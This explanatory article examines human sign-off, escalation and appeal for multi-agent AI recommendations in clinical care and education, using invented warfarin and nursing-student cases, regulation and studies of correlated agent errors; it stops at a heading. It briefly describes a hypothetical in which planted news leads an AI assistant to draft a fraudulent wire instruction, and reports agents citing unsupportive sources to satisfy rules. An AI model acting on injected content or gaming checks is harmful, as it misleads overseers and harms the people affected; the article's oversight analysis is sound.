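# Human approval and appeal for multi-agent AI recommendations in clinical care and education

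## The systems, the people who approve and the people who can appeal

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents with separate jobs pass work to one another to produce one result. In a clinic that result may be a diagnosis, a drug dose or a treatment plan, and in a college it may be a course plan or advice about a degree. The result is only a recommendation until it takes effect, and three arrangements aim to keep the decision with people. A clinician or advisor approves the recommendation before anything happens, someone explains the evidence in plain language, and the patient or student can ask for a person to look again or can challenge the outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Few studies have followed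 multi-agent systems in daily use, so much of the evidence on approval and appeal comes from single models, risk scores, insurance decisions and exam marking.

### From one model call to several agents

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, write one step of an agent's work as y = a(C). C is the context, or all the information the agent currently has; a is an action, such as reasoning, calling a tool or checking earlier work; y is the output. The output is added to C, and the agent chooses its next action from the updated context, repeating this until a stopping condition is met. This loop distinguishes an agent from a single call to the model, which takes in text and returns text once. A multi-agent system runs several loops and uses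 one agent's output as context for another, so if the agent that opens a patient's record misreads it, the others can take the error as fact.

Across fields, these systems tend to divide the work into gathering the facts, retrieving the rules, proposing a recommendation, checking it and writing it up. The advising chatbot in *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) follows this pattern before an advisor sees the draft. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates treatment planning. An agent in the role of general practitioner lists the clinical goals and the conflicts between drugs, then calls in specialist agents. The agents debate for up to five rounds, and if they still disagree, a mediator agent proposes a compromise.

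A risk score does much less. Georgia State University's advising system checks more than 40,000 undergraduates a day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts an advisor when a student goes off track, as Dutta (2026) recounts in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*. "A risk score changes nothing on its own," Dutta writes, and the advisor still has to work out what to do. The University of Arizona's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI* makes the same distinction. It treats flagging a student whose score crosses a threshold as ordinary analytics, and the agentic part begins when the system drafts the outreach, routes it for review and logs the result. This matters for oversight because agents have already chosen the action and written the message when the recommendation reaches a reviewer, who can agree with one click but has to do more work to disagree.

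Whether several agents do better than one depends on the task. In *TartanMaroon*, Dong, Bouamor and colleagues (2026) had one agent propose degree plans while others criticised them from their own domains. On a benchmark of 220 advising queries, the multi-agent system gained up to 31 points on planning tasks, while single agents remained competitive on simple questions. Wu and colleagues found that a single agent did as well as a simulated team across four cases of patients with several illnesses. Four cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a recommendation has been checked well just because the system includes a checking agent.

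### Two invented cases

Both cases below are invented, though the medicine in the blood-thinner case borrows from one of the test cases that Wu and colleagues used.

A 68-year-old woman with an artificial heart valve takes 5 mg of warfarin a day to prevent clots. She develops a urinary infection, and a doctor at a walk-in clinic prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and raises her risk of bleeding. Overnight, her own practice's multi-agent system picks up the new prescription. One agent collects her dose, her diagnosis and her last INR, a blood test in which a higher number means slower clotting. The result is 19 days old. Another agent retrieves the practice's protocol, which allows either a different antibiotic or a 10 to 20 per cent cut in warfarin, with a new INR test between day three and day five. A third proposes 4 mg a day and a test on day four. A checking agent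 finds no conflict with the protocol, and a writing agent drafts a note for her doctor and a message for her. The recommendation takes effect when she takes the first 4 mg tablet. Her record doesn't show that she has hardly eaten since the infection began, which can also raise her INR.

The other case concerns a second-year nursing student who has failed pharmacology and barely passed anatomy. The agents start when his risk score crosses a threshold. One collects his transcript and attendance. Another retrieves the programme's rule that students lose their place after a second failure in a required course. A planning agent compares him with past students who had similar grades and proposes a change of major to public health, where 44 of his 52 credits would still count. A checking agent confirms the prerequisites and his financial aid, and a writing agent drafts an email. The agents have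 no record that he worked night shifts during the bad term and has since stopped.

This recommendation formally takes effect when the registrar changes the student's major, but in practice it may do so earlier, if the student reads the email as a final decision and never signs up to repeat pharmacology. Dutta warns of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, and of systems that quietly nudge first-generation or minority students out of demanding fields. A student who would have made a good nurse may also never find out that the recommendation was wrong, whereas a blood test will expose a bad dose within days.

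### Where a person can act

At sign-off, a named person called the reviewer approves, edits or rejects the recommendation before it takes effect. The woman's doctor can accept 4 mg, choose 4.5 mg, or reject the proposal and change the antibiotic. The student's advisor can send the email, rewrite it, or delete it and ask him to come in and talk.

Sign-off differs from escalation, in which the system hands a case to a person without a request from the patient or student. If the woman's record had contained no INR, the agents might have stopped and passed her to the doctor without proposing a dose. A prescription-renewal programme run by the company Doctronic in Utah uses both. TechTarget reports that its AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, which then went to a physician for review, and escalated the other 28 per cent. Jiang and colleagues use "escalation" differently, for a chatbot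 emailing an advisor because a student has asked for a human, which is closer to a request for human review.

The patient and the student have another chance to supply missing information when they are told the decision. When the doctor or the message tells the woman about her new dose, she hears for the first time what the system assumed about her. If the explanation mentions a blood test from 19 days ago, she has a reason to say that she has been ill and not eating, but she probably won't if it says only that her dose has changed for safety. Similarly, an email that tells the student which term's grades counted most gives him a chance to mention the night shifts.

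Once a decision has taken effect, two remedies remain, and institutions often confuse them. In a human review, a person looks at the case again because the patient or student asked. In an appeal, the patient or student challenges the decision before someone with the power to change it. The two are nearly the same for the woman, since the doctor who looks again can alter the dose over the phone. But suppose the student accepts the change of major and regrets it a month later. A different advisor may read his file, hear about the night shifts and agree that the advice was wrong, but only the nursing programme's progression committee can give him his place back. A college that offers only review can truthfully promise that a person will look at his case, yet leave him no way to get the outcome changed.

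Anyone who re-examines a decision needs the decision record, which stores the data and sources each agent used, what each agent proposed and what the reviewer did. Without it, a second doctor cannot tell whether the colleague who approved the 4 mg dose noticed the date on the blood test.

That colleague may have trusted the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its effect shows up in the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer corrects or rejects. In ordinary work nobody knows how many wrong recommendations slipped through, so an institution may plant some, called seeded errors. Suppose the practice seeds 20 wrong doses among 400 recommendations, with safeguards so that none reaches a patient, and its doctors stop 13. Their catch rate on the seeded errors is 13/20, or 65 per cent. The matching figure for appeals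 is the overturn rate, the share of appeals that change the decision. If 15 of 50 appeals succeed, the overturn rate is 30 per cent, but this covers only the people who appealed.

### What it takes to decide otherwise

Requiring a signature at the end of a process is easy, but people keep authority only if the person who signs could realistically have decided otherwise. To do that, the signer needs information, time, competence and power.

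Several recent works give nearly the same list of what human reviewers need. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who ask for knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. *Beyond Automation*, a conceptual framework for medical responsibility, lists time, authority, training and information, and warns that without them a process with a human in it may remain "substantively machine-led". These works are arguments rather than trials, so they give institutions a sensible list of things to provide but don't show how many more errors reviewers catch as a result.

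In the invented clinical case, information means that the woman's doctor sees the age of the INR result as well as its value. Time is often the scarcest of the conditions. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* cites a Cancer Research UK review in which cancer teams often had less than two minutes to discuss each patient, which is hardly enough to retrace the work of five agents. In the education case, competence means that the advisor knows the nursing programme well enough to ask whether the student could repeat pharmacology over the summer, whereas a new general advisor may not think of it. Power has to be practical as well as formal, because a doctor who has the right to reject a dose but no free appointment to see the patient will tend to approve it.

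Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, extends this reasoning to patients, whose right to refuse AI involvement is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Yu also concedes that the safeguards need flexibility, because explanation and choice can delay urgent treatment in an emergency, and an unconscious patient or a young child needs someone else to exercise the right.

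Abulibdeh (2026) takes a harsher view in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, arguing that human oversight works mostly as "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians' working conditions keep them from seriously questioning the machine's output. If that is right, adding another approval step to the same overloaded day will change little. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* holds that the institution should specify who reviews, when, with what information, scope for judgment and authority to override, and how the review is recorded. Whoever hears an appeal also needs time, information, scope for judgment and, above all, the authority to override.

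### How far such systems are in use

In late 2026 multi-agent recommendations reach some real patients and students, mostly through pilots. The clearest clinical example is Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the company's product a "multi-agent AI health platform" and describes its renewals as autonomous. In practice, however, a doctor must still approve every renewal the AI proposes before it reaches the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The system may not start a treatment or change a dose on its own, so the invented warfarin proposal would be outside its remit.

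Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the proposed renewals and judged 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's own physicians made these assessments and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board had called in April for the programme's immediate suspension, but the state kept it running and removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October Utah added three more clinical AI pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes how clinician oversight in them is loosened in stages. It is unclear whether those systems are multi-agent.

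Hospitals are mostly still at the testing stage. Oxford's TrustedMDT uses one agent to summarise a cancer patient's records, another to stage the disease and a third to draft a treatment plan, but its approved pilot uses anonymous cases and simulated meetings. The Mayo Clinic tried Microsoft's agent orchestrator, software that coordinates such agents, on past records in a staged environment, according to *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*. AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, has gone further and taken histories from real patients in a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that people supervised the conversations in real time and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present a multi-agent version of AMIE in *Towards physician-centered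 oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, but it has been tested only with patient actors.

Universities have moved less formally. Since early 2025, the University of Arizona has run a live pilot of an agentic system for the coaches of its online students, though the system may not be strictly multi-agent. It flags students who need attention and drafts emails that a coach reviews and sends. The university reports a 32-fold increase in "outreach productivity", which measures how much coaches send rather than how students fare, and it was still waiting for the autumn's retention figures. The University of South Carolina has a multi-agent advising assistant that passes high-risk requests to human advisors. Its developers presented it in October in a conference poster, *Scaling Advising* (Blackwell and Shirkey, 2026).

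## Deciding which recommendations need a person's approval

An institution has to decide which recommendations need a person's approval before it designs a sign-off screen. It can require approval for every recommendation, as Utah does for the prescription renewals that Doctronic's agents propose. It can match the depth of review to the risk, so that an advisor glances at a deadline reminder but reads a proposed change of major closely. Or it can send some outputs without review and have staff check only the rest. The University of South Carolina's advising assistant answers complex policy questions itself, with citations, and defers only high-risk requests to advisors, partly to relieve bottlenecks. Students' protection depends on the definition of "high-risk" and the error rate, but the summary by Blackwell and Shirkey gives neither.

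Whoever decides which recommendations need human approval also decides how much harm is acceptable. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* uses the term "unclaimed decision" for a consequential choice, such as where to set a threshold, that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public. The cut-off for human approval can easily become one, because a supplier may ship a default setting that the hospital or college never discusses. A named person or committee should be responsible for the cut-off and able to explain it to the people it affects.

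### What the system may do on its own

One way to decide which recommendations need a person's approval is by how much the system is allowed to do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explain medical topics in general terms, with no advice to the individual | What is an MRI scan? |
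| L1: transform and aggregate | Extract, structure and summarise records or evidence | List the drugs in this discharge note |
| L2: decision support | Recommend something for a particular patient, but take no action | Is an MRI scan appropriate here? |
| L3: agents under supervision | Plan, use software tools and prepare actions that wait for a clinician's sign-off | Gather earlier results, draft the order and queue it |

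At L2 the clinician has to turn the system's text into an order, which adds work and risks copying errors. An L3 system drafts the order itself, but the clinician then no longer has to think about the dose in order to type it, so she has to do more of the checking when she signs. Ye and colleagues expect that some later systems will carry out low-risk steps without individual approval, if the institution has approved that type of step in advance and strictly limits what the agents can access.

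The scale is useful for deciding what evidence to demand from a supplier. For L2, Ye and colleagues want to know how often the system violates guidelines or recommends something the patient must not take. For L3, they also want to know whether every software call and parameter matched the clinical intent, and whether someone can trace each action afterwards. But the scale measures what a system is allowed to do, and is a poor guide to how bad a particular mistake would be. An agent that drafts flu jab reminders would be at L3, the same level as both invented cases.

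Low levels can also be unsafe. Problems at one level carry over into those above it. In the warfarin case, the weakness begins at L1, where an agent summarises a record that doesn't mention the woman's loss of appetite. Ye and colleagues point out that general information (L0) may leave out a warning that matters for one person, so a sound leaflet on urinary infections could be bad guidance for someone on warfarin. An institution that releases all general information without review should at least check which patients will receive it.

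### Sorting one recommendation from another

The decision to require approval must therefore depend on both the autonomy level and the recommendation itself. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that governance should tighten with the clinical consequence, the number and kinds of people affected, the difficulty of reversal and the lack of a genuine, informed choice. Its criteria apply to whole deployments and are not a validated scoring system. For single recommendations, workable criteria are severity, reversibility, source quality, emotional weight and legal effect.

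The severity of the possible harm is enough reason to require a doctor's approval for the warfarin dose, since either a bleed or a clot could kill the woman. In judging reversibility, the institution has to consider whether it could undo the harm as well as the decision. The doctor can change the dose again tomorrow, and the blood test on day four should expose a mistake, but nobody can reverse a brain bleed that happens on day two.

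The proposed change of major is less dangerous but in some ways harder to undo, because only the progression committee can restore the student's place. It also alters his enrolment and may affect his financial aid, so it has legal effect. It carries emotional weight too, because a student who is already struggling would read that he should give up the career he chose. Even if the advice is right, he should hear it from someone who can listen to his answer. A person therefore has to sign off before the email goes out, rather than at the registrar's form.

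Both recommendations rest on weak sources. The comparison behind the student's email reflects whatever advice earlier students received. A reviewer can easily see how old the woman's blood test is, but nothing in the student's record shows that the night shifts are missing. Judging the quality of the sources should therefore include asking what the record could not contain.

Waiting for approval can also cause harm. If the warfarin proposal arrives on a Friday evening and nobody opens it until Monday, the woman spends the weekend taking 5 mg of warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Her practice needs a deadline for such cases and someone on call when the deadline passes. The student's email can wait until his advisor is back from holiday, unless a registration date falls before then.

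Once a doctor has approved a new dose and a test date, a reminder of the test could go out without review, as could a message telling a nursing class the last day to register. Each repeats a fact that a person has already settled, and a typing error would do the recipient little harm. A wrong date would matter more, but software can check it against the approved date more reliably than a tired reader can.

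Software can also enforce other parts of the sorting before a recommendation reaches anyone. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) give example rules for an agent that advises on doses. Every recommended dose must cite an approved pharmacology source. If the drug conflicts with the patient's allergies or current medicines, the software blocks the recommendation and puts the case in a high-severity queue for escalation. In their example, a clinical safety committee owns the rules, and a medical director and the head of information security must approve changes. Kumar and Jha report no clinical results from this approach. Still, it suits cases like the woman's. A rule that blocked any warfarin proposal based on an INR more than seven days old would have sent her to the doctor without a suggested dose, although it would not have revealed that she had stopped eating.

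Rules about citations need more care than rules about dates. Ye and colleagues report that, in automated audits, medical models often cited papers that were only loosely relevant or did not fully support the claim. An agent can satisfy the rule "must cite an approved source" by citing a page of an approved handbook that doesn't support its recommendation. A university advising assistant could have the same problem even if every answer links to the university's policy manual.

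If the system sends only its doubtful cases to a person, nobody reviews the errors it presents with certainty, which are the most worrying ones. Ye and colleagues find that simple measures of a medical model's confidence track its errors only weakly, and that better methods still leave the model overconfident in some cases. High confidence is therefore a poor reason to remove a review, although it makes sense to add one when confidence is low.

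### A second signature for dangerous drugs

A few recommendations may need more than one approval. In *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) propose dual sign-off for drugs with a narrow therapeutic window, meaning that the effective dose is close to the harmful one. In their example, the system sends no order or pharmacy message until a licensed clinician has examined the laboratory values and the agents' reasoning and approved the change in writing. If the drug has a narrow window, a second clinician must then review the change independently and sign as well. The system logs each action with the time and the person's identity. Warfarin is a standard example of a drug with a narrow window, so the woman's 4 mg would need two signatures under this rule.

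Suppose one doctor catches 65 per cent of wrong doses and a second catches 65 per cent independently of the first. Together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 per cent, so they catch about 88 per cent. This calculation holds only if their checks are independent. If both doctors read the same summary, and it doesn't mention that the woman has hardly eaten, neither can catch that error. Each may also check less carefully because a colleague has already signed or will look later.

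Kang and colleagues describe a design but don't test it, so their work cannot show how much of the gain a clinic would see. The arithmetic does suggest that the second clinician adds more by phoning the patient, or by working out a dose from the record before she sees the proposal, than by rereading the same screen. It also suggests requiring a second signature for only a short list of drugs. Signing 20 drafts a day at three minutes each would take an hour of a clinician's day, and a doctor who works alone has no colleague to sign them.

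### What the law requires

An institution cannot decide which recommendations need approval purely by its own judgement, because some laws specify who must be involved. The broadest is the EU AI Act, whose main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the clinic or college, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

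Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 calls for oversight that matches the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so people can review only some outputs as long as someone can really intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts decisions made with no human involvement. The AI Act requires something close to dual sign-off for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but not for drug doses. At least two competent people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

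Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), requiring a person's approval does not stop a system from being classified as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in classifying them. The Commission had not adopted a final version by November 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also treats a combined configuration as a single AI system. A supplier of a multi-agent system would therefore struggle to argue that each agent performs only a harmless supporting task if the agents together recommend a treatment.

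Education tools and medical devices become high-risk by different routes. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, one of which is education. The education uses include deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes and assessing what level of education a person should receive or can reach. If the nursing student's college were in the EU, its system would probably be high-risk, because it uses his results to steer him into another programme. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a tool that only converts transcripts into a common format might be exempt. But the exemption never covers profiling, as Legal 500 notes, and predicting a student's prospects from his grades and attendance looks very much like profiling.

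A medical AI system qualifies as high-risk under the EU AI Act through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that proposes doses for individual patients will usually meet both conditions, but a hospital's appointment scheduler usually won't.

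These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products under Annex I. Both dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless someone significantly changes its design later. However, if it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a state university may have less freedom than a private college with identical software.

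The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it created a way to narrow Article 14 for medical devices. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit certain requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. Under the European Union text, these limits can apply to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore relax the duty to design a medical device for oversight, but a hospital would still have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The provision does not apply to education tools under Annex III.

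In the United States, some states reserve particular decisions to licensed people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. If the woman's doctor rejected the smaller warfarin dose and prescribed a more expensive antibiotic instead, a Californian insurer's agents could recommend refusing to pay for it, but a licensed person would have to decide. The law lets the insurer automate approvals but not refusals, which makes sense if the main fear is that patients will go without care.

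Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act sets a similar limit on therapy. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own and from producing treatment plans that a licensed professional has not reviewed and approved. If the nursing student went to a counselling service in Illinois, its agents could help with appointments but could not send him a plan for his stress without that approval. The law would not cover the academic email, even if it upset him. Insurers and clinics should check whether either state has amended its law before relying on these terms.

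### The cost of reading everything

Where the law leaves a choice, the argument for selective review usually starts with labour. A hypothetical service that produces 200 drafts a day would need 10 hours to review them all at three minutes each. If 40 per cent of the drafts are routine and go out unreviewed, review time falls to 6 hours. But if 2 per cent of those 80 routine drafts are wrong, an average of 1.6 wrong answers a day reach people without review, or 400 over 250 working days.

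This overstates the drawback of selective review, because full review also misses errors. Suppose that 6 per cent of the other 120 drafts are wrong, or 7.2 a day, and that reviewers who read everything catch 65 per cent of errors. Under full review, they would miss 35 per cent of 8.8 wrong drafts, or about 3.1 a day. The number missed under selective review depends on how the institution uses the four hours it saves.

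| Policy | Reviewing time per day | Catch rate on drafts read | Wrong drafts sent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 200, three minutes each | 10 hours | 65% | 3.1 |
| Read 120, three minutes each | 6 hours | 65% | 4.1 |
| Read 120, five minutes each | 10 hours | 80% | 3.0 |

The 80 per cent in the last row is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Suppose R routine drafts and H other drafts are wrong, and staff catch a share c of errors when they read everything and a share d when they read only the non-routine drafts. Full review lets through (1 − c)(R + H) errors, and selective review lets through R + (1 − d)H. Selective review therefore sends out fewer errors only if (d − c)H is greater than cR. With the figures above, the catch rate has to rise from 65 to more than 79 per cent. An institution that saves the four hours instead of spending them on review gets no such rise and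 sends out more errors than before. This comparison treats a wrong library closing time the same as a wrong dose. Good sorting should leave mostly mild errors among the routine drafts, which favours selective review.

The serious objection to sorting recommendations is that no person reviews the ones where nobody expects trouble. Suppose the nursing student asks an advising assistant for the last day to drop pharmacology. The question looks routine, and the assistant can answer it correctly from the calendar. But if his programme counts a late withdrawal as a second failure, he could lose his place by acting on that answer. An advisor who knew his record would have asked why he wanted to drop the course. The danger is greater in a multi-agent system, because the agent that misreads a case may also label it routine, and then the person who might have caught the error won't see it.

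Defenders of selective review reply that people who must approve everything stop reading. Ye and colleagues cite studies of decision support in which users ignored the system's suggestions or accepted them too readily, leaving gaps in oversight even when the system was reasonably accurate. They blame busy workflows, long sessions and uneven cues on the screen. Kumar and Jha use a hypothetical financial firm to show how a person can approve every message with very little review. An AI assistant drafts emails for a manager to approve. After four months without trouble, a planted news story leads the assistant to draft an instruction to wire money to an attacker. The manager, who is busy and used to good drafts, makes small edits and sends it.

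Ye and colleagues would let a system act on fewer tasks than most institutions do. They would rather have a system that acts on 20 per cent of tasks with 99 per cent accuracy and defers the rest than one that acts on 80 per cent with 80 per cent accuracy. Given 200 drafts, the first system would handle 40 and get 0.4 wrong on average, while the second would handle 160 and get 32 wrong, with no indication of which ones. The preference is sensible, but it assumes that the system can identify the 20 per cent of tasks it handles reliably, and their own review of confidence measures gives reason to doubt that it can.

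The objection and the reply can both be right, because tired reviewers and sorting rules both miss errors. The objection is strongest when the agents do their own sorting, so an institution should use fixed rules that the agents cannot alter and send a case to a person whenever information is missing. It should also consider who is asking. The drop date can go straight to most students, but a student one failure away from losing his place should get an advisor. The institution should also keep reading a random sample of the drafts it releases. Reading eight of the 80 routine drafts takes 24 minutes a day, and at a 2 per cent error rate a careful reader will find a mistake about once every six working days.

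An institution with no record of errors in its AI drafts has little basis for letting any go out unreviewed at first. It can start by having people review every draft and recording how often they change each kind. A low rate of changes may mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers have stopped reading. Before the institution lets a kind of draft go out unreviewed, it should plant errors in some of those drafts to check whether reviewers catch them.

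## Showing a reviewer how several agents reached a recommendation

A reviewer of several agents' work often sees only what the last agent wrote. For the woman on warfarin, that is a short note proposing 4 mg a day, perhaps with a statement that the checking agent found no problem. That statement may mean only that one copy of a model checked another copy's work and raised no objection, but a reviewer could mistake it for a second opinion.

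### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the agent that reads the nursing student's transcript records his bare pass in anatomy as a fail. The next agent retrieves the rule that students who fail a second time lose their place. The planning agent then assumes he has already lost his place and looks for the best way for him to leave nursing, and the checking agent confirms that his credits would count towards public health. Every step after the first is reasonable, so an advisor can't find the error from the email and the final check alone and would have to open the transcript.

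In *MedAgentAudit*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for failures like this in 14,400 medical cases. They ran six multi-agent systems on six sets of benchmark questions, three of them with medical images, and repeated the runs with different underlying models. Automated auditors, backed by expert validation, then marked what went wrong at each step. Most misreadings occurred when an agent first read the case, and they often persisted. In one case, an agent described something that was not in the image but still chose the right answer. The group started its discussion from that false description and eventually agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

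More discussion rarely fixed the problem. In 98 per cent of cases the auditors found agents repeating an initial view without re-examining it. In 43 per cent, an agent failed to supply the specialist reasoning its role called for. One system assigned agents to act as a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but not a pathologist, to discuss a slide of cervical tissue. Gu and colleagues advise clinicians to count a later agent as a second opinion only if it goes back to the source material and adds evidence, points out a gap or challenges a claim.

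Agents can also lose facts before the final answer, though this seems to be rarer. For an earlier version of the study, two annotators classified the failures in 3,600 logs by hand. Lost key facts made up 1.7 per cent of the failures, while in 19.7 per cent the agents agreed on a wrong answer because they shared a weakness. But benchmark questions are short, and a real patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, so agents in a clinic may well lose more.

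### What agreement is worth

Take three agents that vote on a yes-or-no question, each of them wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two agents err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If the agents always err together, the error rate stays at 10 per cent and every error is unanimous.

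Real agents fall somewhere in between. Suppose the three agents are right or wrong together in a share s of cases and err independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong in s × 10 + (1 − s) × 2.8 per cent of cases. In this simple model, s is also the correlation between any two agents' errors.

| Correlation of errors (s) | Majority is wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
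| 0 | 2.8% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 87% | 5.8% |
| 0.77 | 8.3% | 94% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

As the agents' errors become more alike, the agents agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the recommendation is right. A hospital that tracked only the agreement rate would think the system was improving.

The 0.77 in the table is a real figure, but it comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different developers on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Errors in drug doses may not behave like errors in forecasts, so the row is an illustration, but the finding suggests that models from three companies do not provide three independent opinions. Using one company's model three times is probably worse. *Correlated Errors in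 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Better agents will therefore make fewer errors, but a vote among them may remove a smaller share of those errors.

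A majority vote among models can discard a correct answer. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. These results are a good reason to show a human reviewer the minority answer, since a person who knows the patient may recognise that it is right.

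A split vote also gives the doctor much more reason to look closely, even though a lone dissenter is usually mistaken. In the independent case above, the agents split two to one 27 per cent of the time, and the majority is wrong in a tenth of those splits. When all three agree, they are wrong about once in 700 cases.

### What happens to the agent that disagrees

The reviewer can use that warning only if the disagreement is still visible at sign-off. Gu and colleagues found that the systems overrode a correct minority in 5 per cent of all cases. The rate was just under 4 per cent when the systems first combined the agents' views, but 17 to 19 per cent when they did so again in the second and third rounds. Only some cases go to further rounds, presumably the harder ones, so the longer discussion may not have caused the rise. In one brain scan, the agent in the radiologist's role correctly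 reported that the fluid-filled spaces were enlarged, but the final answer followed two other agents that called them normal.

The agent that writes the synthesis sometimes follows another agent because of its title, even when the majority disagrees. Two specialist agents held to the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the synthesis agent followed the agent labelled "Radiology". The auditors found this deference to a role, in place of a check of the evidence, in 29 per cent of cases.

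Agreement on the answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons. Three specialist agents picked the same cancer stage while using incompatible rules for counting lymph nodes, and the summarising agent attributed the difference to terminology. A doctor who saw only "all three agree" would not know that at least two of the arguments had to be wrong. She needs to see the reasons side by side, or at least a note that they conflict.

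Whoever configures the system can also shift the result through the instructions given to the agent that makes the final decision. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents that discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn discs and bone press on the spinal cord in the neck. The reports on each case were identical in every run, and only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed. An autocratic chair chose to operate now in 93 per cent of runs, an avoidant chair in 2 per cent, and a chair without a persona in 57 per cent. Nearly all the rulings still included surgery at some point, so the prompts mainly changed its timing.

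A reviewer who checks the prompts for medical instructions might miss the problem. Bai and colleagues also wrote versions that described only the chair's personality and did not mention treatments or tests, and these kept more than half of the effect. In a warfarin system, a decisive chair might lower the dose at once where a cautious one would order a blood test first, and the doctor would see the same kind of confident note either way.

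Some developers treat matching answers across repeated runs of a case as a sign of reliability, but the answers may match only because the agent favours one answer for every patient. In the spine experiment, three runs of the same case gave the same ruling in 50 per cent of cases without a persona, and in 85 to 90 per cent with the autocratic or avoidant one. But a chair that rules "operate now" 93 per cent of the time, whatever the patient, will give three matching rulings about 80 per cent of the time (0.93³) by chance. When the researchers corrected for chance, agreement had not risen. The experiment used simulated meetings and two models, and no clinician reviewed the rulings, so it cannot show which chair was right. Still, the results show that a reviewer should be able to find out which agent made the final choice and under what instructions.

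### Scoring the agreement

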